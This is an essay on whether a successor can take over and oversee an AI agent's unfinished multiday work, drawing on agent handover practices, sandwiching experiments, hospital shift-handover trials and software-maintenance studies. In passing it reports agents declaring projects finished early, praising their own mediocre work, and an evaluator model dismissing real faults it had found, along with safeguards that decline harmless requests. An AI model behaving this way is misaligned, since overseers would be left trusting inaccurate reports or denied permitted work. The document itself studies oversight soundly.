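# Can a newcomer take over and oversee an AI agent's long-running work, and how could this be tested?

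## What it means to take over an agent's unfinished work

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a terminal, a file editor or a browser. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, but an agent asked to find out why a program crashes will keep reading files, changing code and running the program until it judges the job done. According to the guide to Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, the user can watch the agent work, redirect it or walk away. Some runs now last for days, and Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* lists multiday runs among the things that model does better than an earlier one.

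Long-running work often ends up with someone other than whoever began it. This newcomer, or successor, may be a person, a different model or a fresh copy of the same model, and took no part in the predecessor's work. Whether a successor can understand the work, find what is wrong with it and finish it without doing harm matters for productivity. It also matters for oversight, because a person who cannot take over an agent's work has little beyond the agent's own account to go on when deciding whether to trust it.

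### Why long work changes hands

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, distinguishes the agent, which picks the next action, from the harness, which is the surrounding software that runs the loop, carries out the tool calls, stores notes and retries after failures. The trajectory is the full step-by-step record of a run, with its messages, tool calls and results. Chen and colleagues observe that researchers increasingly study trajectories instead of final outcomes, because a single pass or fail at the end reveals less as tasks get longer.

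The model keeps nothing between one step and the next. Fred Hutch (2025) explains in a primer on coding agents that at every step the software puts everything the model needs into a single message, sends it and acts on the reply. The model seems to remember earlier steps because the software resends the record of the session each time. That record has to fit into the context window, which Anthropic's *Context windows* defines as all the text a model can refer to when it produces a response, including the response itself. Most current Claude models have a window of a million tokens (word fragments), and instructions, tool descriptions, files and command outputs all take up space in it. Accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect known as "context rot".

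When the context window fills up, the software can summarise the earlier part of the conversation and let the agent carry on with the shortened history (compaction), or clear the window and start a fresh agent with a structured handover (a context reset). Anthropic drew this distinction in a 2026 engineering post and treated only the reset as a change of agent. But the model keeps nothing between calls, so compaction is also a small handover, and anything the summary leaves out is lost unless it also exists in a file.

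A larger context window delays this but doesn't prevent it. Chen and colleagues point out that a system can have a very long context window and still start every session with no memory of earlier ones. Sessions end for ordinary reasons, such as a time limit on a shared computing cluster. Users also switch to newer or cheaper models, and sometimes the switch is automatic. For example, Claude Fable 5's safeguards may decline harmless requests in cybersecurity or the life sciences, and developers can set the software to send those requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, so a different model answers partway through a job.

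The people working with an agent can also change. In Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026), a tutorial for academic labs, collaborators put new instructions into a shared file, which the software periodically feeds to the running agent. Any of them can redirect work that someone else started, even without knowing what has happened so far.

### How agents hand over to fresh copies of themselves

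Developers have already had to solve a version of the handover problem to get long jobs finished. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* compared such jobs to a software project whose engineers work in shifts, each arriving with no memory of the previous shift. Anthropic had run Claude Opus 4.5 in a loop, with compaction, and asked it to build a copy of the claude.ai website. Often the agent tried to build everything at once and ran out of context halfway through a feature. In the next session, it found half-written, undocumented code, had to guess what had happened, and spent much of its time getting the basic application to work again. Later in a project, an agent starting a new session would see that much had already been built and declare the job finished.

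Anthropic's solution relied mostly on written records. A first session, with its own prompt, writes a start-up script, a progress log and a list of over 200 features, each marked as failing. It also makes the first entry in git, the version-control system programmers use to save successive states of a project with a note on each. Every later session makes limited progress and then leaves the project in a "clean state", meaning orderly, documented code without major bugs, on which another developer could start a new feature straight away. The feature list addresses the problem of agents declaring the project finished too early by showing a successor what is missing as well as what is there. These methods came from building web applications, but according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem*, the company thought some of the lessons would probably carry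 over to fields such as scientific research, and left open whether one general agent or several specialised ones would do better.

A scientific case followed within months. Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The agent kept a progress file listing the current status, completed tasks, accuracy figures, known limitations, and approaches that had failed and why. The earlier Anthropic tutorial on the same project ranks the failed approaches as the most important entry, because later sessions will otherwise repeat them. It also recommends having each new session read the status and next steps before writing any code. Over a few days, with several restarts, the agent's solver came within one percent of an established reference program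 on the main outputs, but it was not acceptably accurate under all conditions.

By late 2026 these habits had become standard advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends free text for progress notes, a structured file for test results and git for the history. A fresh session should read all three and then run a basic test of the whole system by hand before it adds anything. Only the test gives the successor evidence that does not depend on what the predecessor chose to write down. The guide has a stricter rule for agents that handle payments or figures other people rely on. Such an agent may state that a check took place only if a tool result in the current session showed it, and must otherwise name whoever reported it. This is a good rule for any successor because it separates inherited claims from verified ones.

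Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* includes a sample instruction for writing summaries. A summary should keep the problems and how the agent dealt with them, the options it tried or set aside and why, and the exact wording of decisions and constraints. It should also state where the work stands, what remains open, and any names, numbers or links that would be hard to reconstruct. The user's words should be preserved more carefully than the model's own reasoning, which can be reduced to its conclusions. OpenAI's template for execution plans, reproduced in the bookmark collection *AI Prompts, Patterns, and Rules*, goes further by treating the plan's reader as a complete beginner who has only the current files and the plan.

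Nobody has settled how often agents should hand over their work, if at all. OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work*, a 2026 guide to its coding agent Codex, suggests keeping one long-lived conversation for important work so that old decisions stay available, though this may cost more. Anthropic has changed its approach more than once. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up early as it neared what it believed was its limit, and compaction did not fix this, so the company's engineers relied on resets. They dropped the resets with Opus 4.5, which largely lacked this habit, although the newer harness also had a separate planner and evaluator, so the model was not the only change. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* concludes that a harness contains assumptions about what a model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve. Yet the company's *Prompting best practices* again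 advises developers to consider a fresh start over compaction, this time because recent models are so good at working out the state of a project from its files.

These practices share a limit for oversight, because the successor most needs to find the predecessor's mistakes, and the predecessor writes the notes. Anthropic's engineers found that agents confidently praise their own work even when a human observer can see that it is mediocre. A progress file with the same bias can be clear and seemingly complete but still wrong.

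### Understanding, spotting errors and continuing safely

Taking over involves three separate abilities, which can differ widely, as this example shows. Suppose an agent is moving a shop's records into a new database. It has converted eight of twelve tables, emailed 4,000 customers about the change, and mixed up day and month in many of the order dates. Then the session ends, and three colleagues each try to take over from the same point.

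Anna reads the notes and can say which tables remain and that the emails have gone out. She does not notice that the dates are wrong, and she builds the new invoice table from them. Ben sees at once that an order from 3 May is now dated 5 March. But he does not know how far the job had got, so he corrects the script and reruns it from the start, which sends 4,000 customers a second email. Carla cannot follow the notes and sees nothing odd about the dates. She discards the converted tables and gets a correct database by running a commercial conversion tool on the untouched originals, and she sends no more emails.

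Anna understood the state of the work, Ben spotted the error, and Carla finished safely. A test that scored only the final database would rank Carla first, although she oversaw nothing. A handover test therefore needs a restart comparison, in which the successor discards the inherited work and starts over.

Real projects show similar gaps. Mishra-Sharma, who is not a specialist in that field, followed the solver's progress through its git history and learned a surprising amount of physics from it. Meanwhile, the agent spent hours on bugs that, by his account, a cosmologist would have spotted instantly, and for a while it tested the program at only one parameter setting. An outsider can therefore follow the work through a readable history and still miss faults that only an insider would see. A reviewer may also spot a fault and fail to act on it. When Anthropic's engineers set up Claude as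 a separate evaluator of another agent's software, early versions found real problems, then dismissed them as minor and approved the work. It took several rounds of changes to the evaluator's instructions before the engineer in charge found its grading reasonable.

### Taking over, reviewing and watching

Review is a more familiar form of oversight that resembles a takeover. A reviewer judges a finished result, which doesn't change during the review. Its author claims that it is complete, so any defect counts against it. A successor gets work that nobody claims is complete, and so cannot read every defect as a mistake. A failing test may point to a bug or to a feature that the predecessor had not reached yet. An unfamiliar file may be rubbish or somebody's half-finished work, and *Prompting best practices* specifically warns agents against discarding such files to get past an obstacle. The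 successor must also act, and may do damage that a reviewer, who only reads and judges, cannot.

Someone who monitors a run live sees each step in order and can stop a harmful action before it takes effect. A successor takes over after some actions, such as sending emails, have already taken effect, and has to reconstruct the order of events from whatever record exists.

In practice, taking over unfinished work overlaps with live monitoring and with review. Mishra-Sharma checked on his agent from his phone while queuing for coffee, which is hardly live monitoring, and the work was not ready for review. Anyone who checks on a multiday run only now and then is in a position much like a successor's at each visit, especially after a long gap.

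### Sandwiching, the earlier test of a weaker overseer

Researchers already have a method, called "sandwiching", for testing whether someone less capable than an AI system can still supervise it. Ajeya Cotra's 2021 essay *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* proposed practising on models that already outdo some people at some task, and Bowman and colleagues developed the idea into an experimental protocol in 2022. The model's ability falls between that of two groups of people. Non-experts, who could neither do the task nor supervise the model unaided, try to get good work out of it using an oversight technique. Experts, who can judge the work reliably, then check the outcome. The closer the model's performance under non-expert supervision comes to its performance under expert supervision, the better the technique. In one simple version, the non-experts see only the abstract of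 a scientific paper, the model can read all of it, and people who have read the whole paper act as the experts.

Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, applied the protocol to planning websites. A non-expert with a vague idea of what they wanted answered a series of small multiple-choice and ranking questions, and the model used the answers to write a requirements document. The score was the share of the user's true requirements that the document met. Over 37 test cases, GPT-5 scored 0.67 this way, against 0.48 when the coding tool Codex wrote the document without asking anything. The headline gain of 54 percent is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.55 with the protocol and 0.36 with free-form conversation, but Gemini's own coding tool scored 0.46 with no conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only slightly over not asking, from 0.60 to 0.62.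 In these main experiments, one language model played the non-expert and another did the grading, so the results are better evidence about the questioning technique than about human overseers.

Sandwiching gives a handover test its most useful feature, an independent check on whether the weaker party succeeded. But it doesn't include a handover, since the non-expert in Zhou and colleagues' study is there from the first request and inherits nothing. The non-expert also lacks skill, while a successor may be as skilled as the predecessor and lack only the history. A person who takes over from a strong model will often lack both, and a good experiment would vary skill and knowledge of the history separately.

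The proposed handover test would examine a takeover as a whole. The successor would receive a project at a saved point, sometimes with a planted fault, and would have to describe its state, find what is wrong and finish it. So far, researchers have mostly studied these parts separately. Some interrupt one model and let another resume, some ask at which step a recorded run went wrong, and some measure how well reviewers tell sound work from faulty work or how often agents repeat completed actions. Good results on each part would not guarantee a good takeover, because someone told to look for a fault is in a different position from someone who has a job to finish and reassuring notes.

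## What hospital studies show about shift handover

Doctors pass unfinished work to each other every evening, and researchers have followed thousands of patients to see how these handovers affect them. An agent's project differs from a patient in some important ways, but the researchers have already run into many of the problems a handover test for agents would face, such as how to tell whether a complete handover is also a safe one.

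### A shift change on the ward

*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018) describes evening handover at Vancouver General Hospital. Six day teams looked after 100 to 110 patients. They left at about six o'clock, and one senior resident (a doctor in specialist training) covered all of the patients until seven the next morning. Half an hour was too short to go through a hundred patients, so the day doctors chose the ones they thought might need attention. Over twelve weeks, the night doctors recorded 1,150 cases in which they heard about a patient or dealt with one. The day team had formally handed over the patient in only 473 of these. The rest reached the night doctor some other way, for example through a nurse's question.

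What the outgoing doctor mentions also varies a lot. *Patient handoffs and multi-specialty trainee perspectives across an institution* (Williams, Sebok-Syer and colleagues, 2023) reports a 2014 survey of 687 trainee doctors at Stanford. Only about two-thirds of those who answered the relevant questions said handovers consistently mentioned limits on resuscitation for the patients who had them, and about the same share said someone consistently checked whether the receiver had understood. One trainee recalled a handover without the resuscitation details, which "led to confusion when the patient became unstable overnight". Another wanted every handover to include "Things NOT to change overnight".

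I-PASS is a handover format that the paediatrician Amy Starmer and her team developed to prevent such omissions. Its letters stand for five parts. Suppose the patient is a six-year-old girl with asthma:

- Illness severity comes first. The girl is stable, but the night doctor should keep an eye on her.
- The patient summary covers why she came in, what has happened since, how the doctors now assess her and what they plan.
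- The action list sets out what the night doctor has to do, such as checking her oxygen level at ten. If there is nothing to do, the outgoing doctor has to say so, because a blank could also mean that they forgot.
- Situation awareness and contingency planning covers what might go wrong and what to do then. If her breathing gets faster, the night doctor should give another dose and call the specialist.
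- Synthesis by the receiver means that the night doctor repeats the main points back and asks about anything unclear.

Only the repeating back gives the outgoing doctor any evidence of what the newcomer has taken in.

### Whether better handovers prevent harm

The best-known evidence for I-PASS comes from Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*. They measured errors for six months at nine hospitals that train paediatricians, spent six months introducing the format, and then measured errors for another six months at the same time of year. Residents got a two-hour workshop, role-playing practice and an online module, and senior doctors watched their handovers and gave feedback. Research nurses searched patients' records and incident reports for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each one without knowing whether it came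 from before or after the change.

Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell by 23 percent, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Preventable harm fell by 30 percent, from 4.7 to 3.3 events per 100 admissions. The residents' spoken handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient both before and after.

No comparison group of hospitals went without I-PASS throughout, so something else could have improved in the meantime. Starmer and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot prove cause and effect. But they have one good argument that I-PASS helped. Harm not caused by errors stayed at about 3 events per 100 admissions, and it should probably have fallen too if the patients had simply been less ill in the second period or the nurses less thorough in their searches. However, the nurses who collected the cases knew which period they were in, and the two doctors who classified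 the cases agreed only about 70 percent of the time.

The results varied by type of error and by hospital. Medication errors, the largest group, barely changed. Errors of diagnosis fell from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, but the largest fall was in a mixed category of "other and multifactorial" errors, so it is hard to tell how the format helped. Handovers became more complete at all nine hospitals, so scoring only the handovers would have made all nine look like successes. But errors fell significantly at only six, and at one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, possibly by chance.

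Tam and colleagues had a stronger design but recorded far fewer errors. They randomly assigned nine ward teams to handover training and nine to continue as usual. The trained teams had a 45-minute session on which patients to mention and what to say about them, and were given a fixed time and a quiet room for handover. They handed over about a third more patients, 63 per 1,000 patient-nights against 47. Reviewers found errors in 12 of the trained teams' 250 patients (4.8 percent) and 8 of the other teams' 196 (4.1 percent). With so few errors, the result is compatible with anything from half as many errors after training to nearly three times as many, so it neither supports nor contradicts the I-PASS study.

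The reviewers also looked for errors only among patients whom a day team had handed over. They therefore missed any patient who got worse after a team forgot to mention them, an omission the training aimed to prevent. The trial did count deaths and transfers to intensive care among all patients and found no clear difference, but only 15 patients in the whole trial went to intensive care. The training also changed behaviour less than the researchers had hoped, since only about half of the trained teams' handovers took place face to face.

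Other researchers have mostly measured the handover itself. In *Improving Handoffs Between Operating Room and Pediatric Intensive Care Teams*, Malenka, Nett and colleagues (2018) gave staff at a children's hospital in New Hampshire a checklist for children arriving from surgery. Over 52 handovers, the share of checklist items that staff discussed rose from 56 to 81 percent. Pain scores and the timing of antibiotics did not change significantly. The rise is partly due to the method, because staff held a laminated copy of the list that the observer used to score them.

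Senior doctors can learn I-PASS as well. Fitzgerald, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) introduced it among 567 senior doctors at a Boston children's hospital in *Effect of a Multispecialty Faculty Handoff Initiative on Safety Culture*. Within ten months, the share of observed handovers with all five parts rose from 62 to 100 percent. In surveys, the doctors' ratings of handover safety rose from 46 to 54 percent positive, but the response rate was twice as high in the second survey as in the first, so part of this rise may reflect who replied. The researchers did not measure harm to patients.

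### The dispute over changing anaesthetists

During a long operation, one anaesthetist sometimes hands over to another and does not return, while the surgeons carry on. This resembles taking over an agent's run more closely than a ward handover does, because the successor has to finish a single job already under way.

The largest study reviewed in *Does intraoperative anesthesia handovers associated with adverse outcomes?* (Zou, Chen and Zhang, 2026) followed 313,066 adults who had major surgery in Ontario between 2009 and 2015. Among the 5,941 patients whose anaesthetist handed over completely, 44 percent died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days, against 29 percent of the others. Adjusting for age, illness, the type and length of surgery and several other factors reduced the gap to 6.8 percentage points, or roughly one more bad outcome for every 15 handovers.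 *Association Between Handover of Anesthesiology Care and 1-Year Mortality Among Adults* (Sun and colleagues, 2022) reports that heart surgery patients in Ontario also had a higher risk of death after a handover, both within 30 days and within a year.

The only randomised trial in the review, HandiCAP, did not find that handovers made outcomes worse. Meersch and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality*, assigned 1,817 seriously ill patients at 12 German centres either to a complete change of anaesthetist or to none. Bad outcomes of the same three kinds occurred in 30 percent of patients with a handover and 33 percent of those without one. Deaths were also slightly less common after a handover (19 against 30), though chance could easily account for that.

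The trial's margin of error runs from 6.8 percentage points fewer bad outcomes after a handover to 1.9 points more, while the adjusted Ontario figures run from 4.5 to 9.1 points more. These ranges do not overlap, so the trial's size alone does not explain why it failed to detect the increase seen in Ontario. Either the studies measured different things or at least one of them is biased.

Bias in the Ontario figures is a plausible explanation. An operation that goes badly takes longer and is then more likely to run past the end of somebody's shift, in which case the trouble causes the handover. In Ontario, operations with a handover lasted a median of 275 minutes, against 180 for those without, and 42 percent of them were urgent or emergency cases, against 27 percent of the rest. The researchers could adjust for duration and urgency, but they worked from billing and hospital records, which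 did not show when during the operation the handover took place or how the patient was doing at that moment. HandiCAP assigned handovers at random, so the difficult operations should have been spread about evenly across the two groups.

The German trial may also have tested a less risky kind of handover. It left out operations at night and at weekends, when tiredness matters most, according to a summary of Meersch's talk on the site Rethinking Clinical Trials. The researchers told the outgoing anaesthetists what to pass on, but not how to do it. A supervising anaesthetist also looked after three or four operating theatres at once, so somebody who knew the case may well have stayed on after the handover. In Ontario, one physician typically looks after one patient and leaves after a complete handover. The supervisors in the German trial also knew which patients were taking part, according to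 a conference report by ESAIC, the European anaesthesiology society, and could have taken extra care with them.

Both explanations are probably partly right. HandiCAP is the better evidence for planned daytime operations with a supervisor nearby, and it suggests that a change of anaesthetist does little harm on average. It doesn't show what happens when an exhausted anaesthetist hands over an emergency at night and nobody else there knows the patient.

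Zou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that handovers are generally associated with more deaths and complications. They pooled HandiCAP with 13 cohort studies and found a 44 percent higher risk of the combined outcome. This number is hard to reconcile with their own table. Six of the eight studies behind it have adjusted estimates between 0.89 and 1.12, where 1 means no difference, and no sensible average of all eight comes near 1.44. Perhaps some of the figures they pooled were not fully adjusted. In any case, pooling doesn't remove a bias that most of the studies share, and the studies' results varied far more than chance would explain.

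### Fresh eyes and inherited diagnoses

A handover can also help, because an incoming anaesthetist who hasn't watched the dials, the drugs and the patient change slowly over hours may notice something the first one has stopped seeing. In 1982, Cooper and colleagues examined mishaps around such changes of staff. *Tacit Handover, Overt Mishap*, on the US patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, lists some of the errors they traced to poor handovers, including wrong drugs or doses and a switch to a technique that was unsafe for the patient. But in earlier interviews with anaesthetists, preliminary results from one hospital showed that changes of staff had caused about as many incidents as they had revealed or corrected. The balance looked very different at another hospital, so these interviews give no general rate at which newcomers find errors.

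In a later study of 140,754 operations by Terekhov and colleagues, which Zou and colleagues include in their review, permanent handovers had no clear association with bad outcomes, but short breaks were associated with slightly fewer. Breaks may help because a second person looks at the patient, and the first comes back rested and still knows the case. But anaesthetists probably prefer to take breaks when an operation is going well, which would produce the same pattern even if breaks had no benefit.

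The opposite danger is that the newcomer accepts the predecessor's conclusion without checking it. Suppose a man comes in with pain in his upper stomach. The first doctor suspects an inflamed stomach lining, but the man could be having a heart attack, which sometimes causes the same pain. At the evening handover, the doctor's guess becomes "gastritis, waiting for a bed". By the next morning, a third doctor sees what looks like an established diagnosis, and nobody remembers that it began as a guess. Doctors call this diagnostic momentum. Language models can go wrong in a similar way when they inherit a misleading history.

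Repeating the handover back does not protect against a wrong diagnosis, because the night doctor can repeat it perfectly. Contingency planning should help more, at least if the outgoing doctor adds what would change their mind, such as pain that spreads to the arm. Diagnostic errors fell in the I-PASS study, which fits this idea. But Starmer and colleagues did not separate diagnoses that doctors had inherited from those they had made themselves, so nobody can tell whether the newcomers became more sceptical or simply better informed. A direct test would plant a plausible but wrong diagnosis in the handover and count how many newcomers question it.

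### What the sender believes and the receiver knows

People who hand over work tend to think they have explained it well. *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* (Huber, Moyano and Blondon, 2024) cites an earlier study in which the most important point about a patient did not get across in 60 percent of cases, although the doctor handing over was convinced that the receiver had understood it. Asking the sender is therefore a poor way to measure how well a handover went.

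In a simulation in Geneva, Huber and colleagues had each of 30 doctors take over four invented patients, answer nurses' calls about two of these and two new ones, and then hand all six over to a colleague. Three senior doctors had agreed beforehand on a list of what a good handover of each patient would contain. On average, the participants passed on only about half of the items on this list, and about 60 percent of what they said was not on it. Supervisors with several more years of experience did no better than residents. Longer handovers were more complete, but lengthening them takes a lot of time when there are dozens of patients to discuss.

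Another panel of experts might have listed different items, so the exact percentages don't mean much. Some omissions are still hard to excuse. More than half of the handovers included nothing about what might go wrong or what to do if it did. When the participants received a handover, all of them asked questions, but only one repeated the information back, and only for one patient. Asking questions helps receivers fill the gaps they notice, but it can't reveal what they have misunderstood without realising it.

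A few researchers have tested the receiver directly. PPAHS's *Could Intraoperative Handoff Checklists Prevent Medical Errors?* (2015) describes a study at Massachusetts General Hospital in which Aalok Agarwala and colleagues compared handovers between anaesthetists before and after the introduction of a checklist. When staff used the checklist, they passed on more about drugs and fluids, and a larger share of the incoming anaesthetists could recall information about the patient. Recall is a better measure of a handover than a count of what the sender said, although an anaesthetist can recall a fact and still fail to act on it.

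Other high-risk workplaces rely less on the person handing over. In *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (2004), Patterson and colleagues described shift changes in space mission control, at nuclear power plants and in dispatch centres for trains and ambulances. In one strategy they observed, incoming staff look through the logs and recent changes before they talk to the person who is leaving, so they arrive with their own questions and can notice when that person's account doesn't match the record. In another, staff delay the transfer of responsibility while the situation is unstable. Both strategies would be easy to copy for an agent's project, since the record already exists and the work can usually wait.

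### Which measures carry over to agents' work

The Geneva method needs little change to test handovers of an AI agent's work. People who know a project could list in advance what a successor needs to know, then check how much of it is in the handover record and how much the successor can state after reading the record. The predecessor could also predict what the successor will understand, which would show whether agents overestimate how clear their notes are, as doctors do with their explanations. Whoever writes the notes shouldn't see the list, or the result will have the same weakness as the checklist study in New Hampshire. The error count must also cover the whole project, including parts the notes don't mention, to avoid repeating the gap in the Vancouver trial.

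HandiCAP compared handover with no handover, which is even easier to do with agents. A patient can only go through an operation once, so Meersch and colleagues needed hundreds of patients in each group to average out the differences between them. With agents, the project itself can be copied from one checkpoint, so the original agent can carry on while ten successors each take over an identical copy and others start again from nothing. This would remove most of the kind of doubt that surrounds the Ontario figures, because every successor would inherit the same problems.

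Deaths, readmissions and complications don't have a good equivalent in agent work. About a third of the patients in HandiCAP had a bad outcome whoever looked after them, so the effect of one forgotten fact is very hard to detect. Patients also often recover despite a mistake, whereas a wrong formula in a spreadsheet stays wrong. Designers of a test for agents can plant faults whose cause and correct repair they know, so the test needs far fewer cases.

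A patient also keeps providing new evidence after the handover. If the night doctor has misunderstood something, a monitor may sound an alarm or a nurse may call. A database full of swapped dates gives no such warning, so the successor will find the fault only by looking for it. However, the successor usually has more time to look than a doctor does. The two and a half minutes that a resident spends on each patient therefore don't indicate how long somebody should spend on several days of an agent's work.

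The night doctor also often has a more limited job, keeping patients safe until the day team returns, so leaving things alone can be the right decision. An agent's successor has to finish the project, often with no predecessor to ask, so a test that rewarded only caution would favour people who did nothing. In most of these studies, one trained doctor took over from another. None tested a newcomer much less able than the predecessor, as a person taking over from a strong model may be.

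## How people take over unfamiliar software

Programmers regularly take over each other's work, and they inherit a set of files with some notes, much like what an agent leaves behind. They are usually less hurried than staff on a hospital ward, but the previous programmer may have left the company long before the newcomer has a question. A program can also keep running for years while people steadily make it worse.

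### What the authors know and the documents leave out

The most pessimistic view of such takeovers comes from the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers mainly produce their own knowledge of how a program deals with some part of the world. He called this knowledge a theory, using the word in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory in this sense can do something well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Naur considered the program text and its documentation secondary, and thought they could never contain the whole theory.

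If a program charges late fees in a library, the people who wrote it can explain which of the library's activities each part of the code represents, and which activities they left out because they didn't matter. They can say why the fee stops rising after thirty days. If the library starts lending laptops, they can also judge whether a laptop is enough like a book for the existing rules to cover it. Changing a program well depends on this last ability, and Naur thought nobody could reduce it to rules, just as nobody could write rules for recognising a face or a tune.

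His main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. The second group had the annotated code, full documentation, and a lot of written discussion of the design, and could ask the first group for advice. Yet in several major cases, the second group proposed patches that would have ruined the compiler's simple structure because the patches didn't use facilities that the documentation discussed at length. The first group noticed this instantly and suggested simple alternatives. Other programmers later took over the second compiler without the first group's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but it was no longer useful because so many additions had piled up on it.

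Naur concluded that newcomers have to work closely with people who already have the theory, much as someone learning an instrument needs a teacher. He considered a program dead once the team that had its theory broke up, even if the program still ran. He called reviving the theory from documents alone "strictly impossible". He advised a new team to throw the old program away and solve the problem from scratch, which he expected to cost no more and perhaps less.

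Naur's strong claim is that newcomers cannot recover the original programmers' theory from what they wrote down. But he also allowed that newcomers reviving a program might, with great effort, build a theory of their own, which might differ from the original and not quite fit the code. This weaker claim is much easier to believe. It is also less discouraging, because a successor who only has to finish the work safely may manage with a theory that the predecessor would not have recognised.

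The evidence for both claims is thin. Naur relied on two cases that he knew from his own work or from people involved. In the second, a 200,000-line system for monitoring factories, the people who understood it best had worked on it full time for several years. A program's authors have nearly always spent more time with it than newcomers have, so cases like these can't show whether the documents lacked something or the newcomers hadn't had long enough to learn the program. Naur complained that nobody had properly tested programming methods in controlled experiments.

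Still, his view leads to predictions about an agent's project. A successor who has the files and notes but nobody to ask should be able to make changes that work but don't fit the design, and the harm should appear only after several such changes. Questioning the predecessor should help more than reading another page of notes. Starting again should often take about as little work as carrying on.

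It is less clear who has the theory of a program that an agent wrote. Naur tied theories to human beings, so by his definition such a program may be dead from the start, unless the person who directed the agent understood what it was doing. The agent can still answer questions if somebody reopens the session, which is part of Ryle's test. But it would answer from much the same record that the successor can read, and it might make up a plausible reason for a choice that had none. The agent's trajectory does contain things that the documents in Naur's example probably lacked, such as every failed attempt. I doubt that more text alone would have changed his mind, though, given how much the second compiler group overlooked in the documents they had.

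### How long it takes to learn a project

In the field study *The Ramp-Up Problem in Software Projects* (1998), Sim and Holt interviewed four newcomers, whom they called "software immigrants" because they compared joining a software team to moving to a new country for work. One of the study's main findings, according to Mehrotra and Berry's *Role of Domain Ignorance in Software Development*, was that mentoring is an effective but inefficient way to train newcomers. The newcomers' first tasks were often open-ended, and administrative problems were a major frustration.

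Ten years later, for *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job*, Begel and Simon spent 85 hours watching eight recent graduates during their first six months at Microsoft. The graduates could program and write design specifications, and they persisted with difficult problems. Begel and Simon grouped the ways the graduates got stuck under communication, collaboration, technical matters, cognition and orientation. In a chapter of Oram and Wilson's *Making Software* (2010), they traced many of these problems to poor communication skills and social naivety, and recommended intensive mentoring in the first month.

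Naur would have expected mentoring to help, but some of the problems graduates have, such as not knowing when they may interrupt a colleague, have little to do with the theory of a program. Dagenais, Ossher and colleagues pointed out in *Moving into a New Software Project Landscape* that in studies of recent hires, being new to a project is confounded with being new to a company. They studied 18 newcomers on 18 projects to find out what people have to learn about a project and what gets in their way.

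Mehrotra and Berry later reread 14 of these interviews. In the case closest to a handover, a newcomer led a team that was supposed to take over another team's project. The original team did not want to give it up, and she had to deal with rude comments, outdated documentation and long waits for replies. An agent has no project to defend, but its notes can be just as outdated.

Mehrotra and Berry wanted to know whether ignorance can be useful. In an earlier survey, software managers had said that not knowing a field helps people with tasks such as identifying security risks and reviewing design documents, because they question what an expert takes for granted. The managers thought it made fixing bugs harder. A colleague of Mehrotra and Berry suggested that fixing a bug involves two tasks, and that ignorance might help with finding the fault but hinder repairing it. This would fit the idea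 that an incoming anaesthetist may notice what the first one has stopped seeing. However, the managers also thought that ignorance made it harder to inspect code, which a successor would often have to do to find faults in an agent's work. The interviews gave only "very marginal support" to the idea that newcomers do better on tasks where ignorance is thought to help.

Developers take a long time to become fluent in an unfamiliar project. In three small and medium-sized projects, the number of tasks they finished each month rose for a few months after they joined and then levelled off. In a large project, it took up to a year to level off. These counts understate the time needed to become fluent, because developers get harder and more important tasks as they gain experience. When adjusted for difficulty, their productivity kept rising throughout the three years of measurements.

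Someone who takes over an agent's run will rarely have months to learn the project first. Succeeding at an easy first task would also be weak evidence that they understand the rest of the project.

### Extending code that somebody wrote with AI help

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) is a preregistered study that tested whether code is harder to take over if the original developer used an AI assistant. The 151 people who completed the tasks, 95 percent of them professional developers, all worked on versions of the same small Java web application for finding recipes.

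In the first phase, participants added a feature to the application. Those who liked working with AI assistants used them, and the others did not. They produced 39 working solutions with AI help and 37 without. The median time was 31 percent shorter with AI, but the groups also differed in other ways, such as Java experience.

In the second phase, 75 new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to extend it further. They didn't know the solution's original author and were not allowed to use AI. Borg and colleagues measured how long the participants took, how much of the final code the automatic tests covered, and how productive the participants felt. The researchers also calculated a code health score from 1 to 10, which falls when a program contains known signs of poor structure, such as duplicated code.

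| Result of the second phase | First author used AI (40 people) | First author did not (35 people) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Mean code health (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Mean felt productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. Times varied so much that, despite the observed 37-minute difference, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more for the AI-assisted code. A second analysis found that code health was a tenth of a point better when the first author was a habitual AI user, a difference too small to matter much in practice.

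The experiment makes a large disadvantage unlikely but could easily have missed a moderate one. Borg and colleagues wanted at least 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them a 57 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect and a 17 percent chance of detecting a small one.

The times are also rough. About half the participants took breaks, and most of these later estimated their working time to the nearest half hour. Many were unfamiliar with modern Java or struggled to set up their computers, so the times partly reflect problems unrelated to the inherited code. One participant reported spending an hour and a half on the second task, but probably less than five minutes on the code changes. Random assignment should have spread such problems evenly between the groups, but they still make a real difference between the groups harder to detect.

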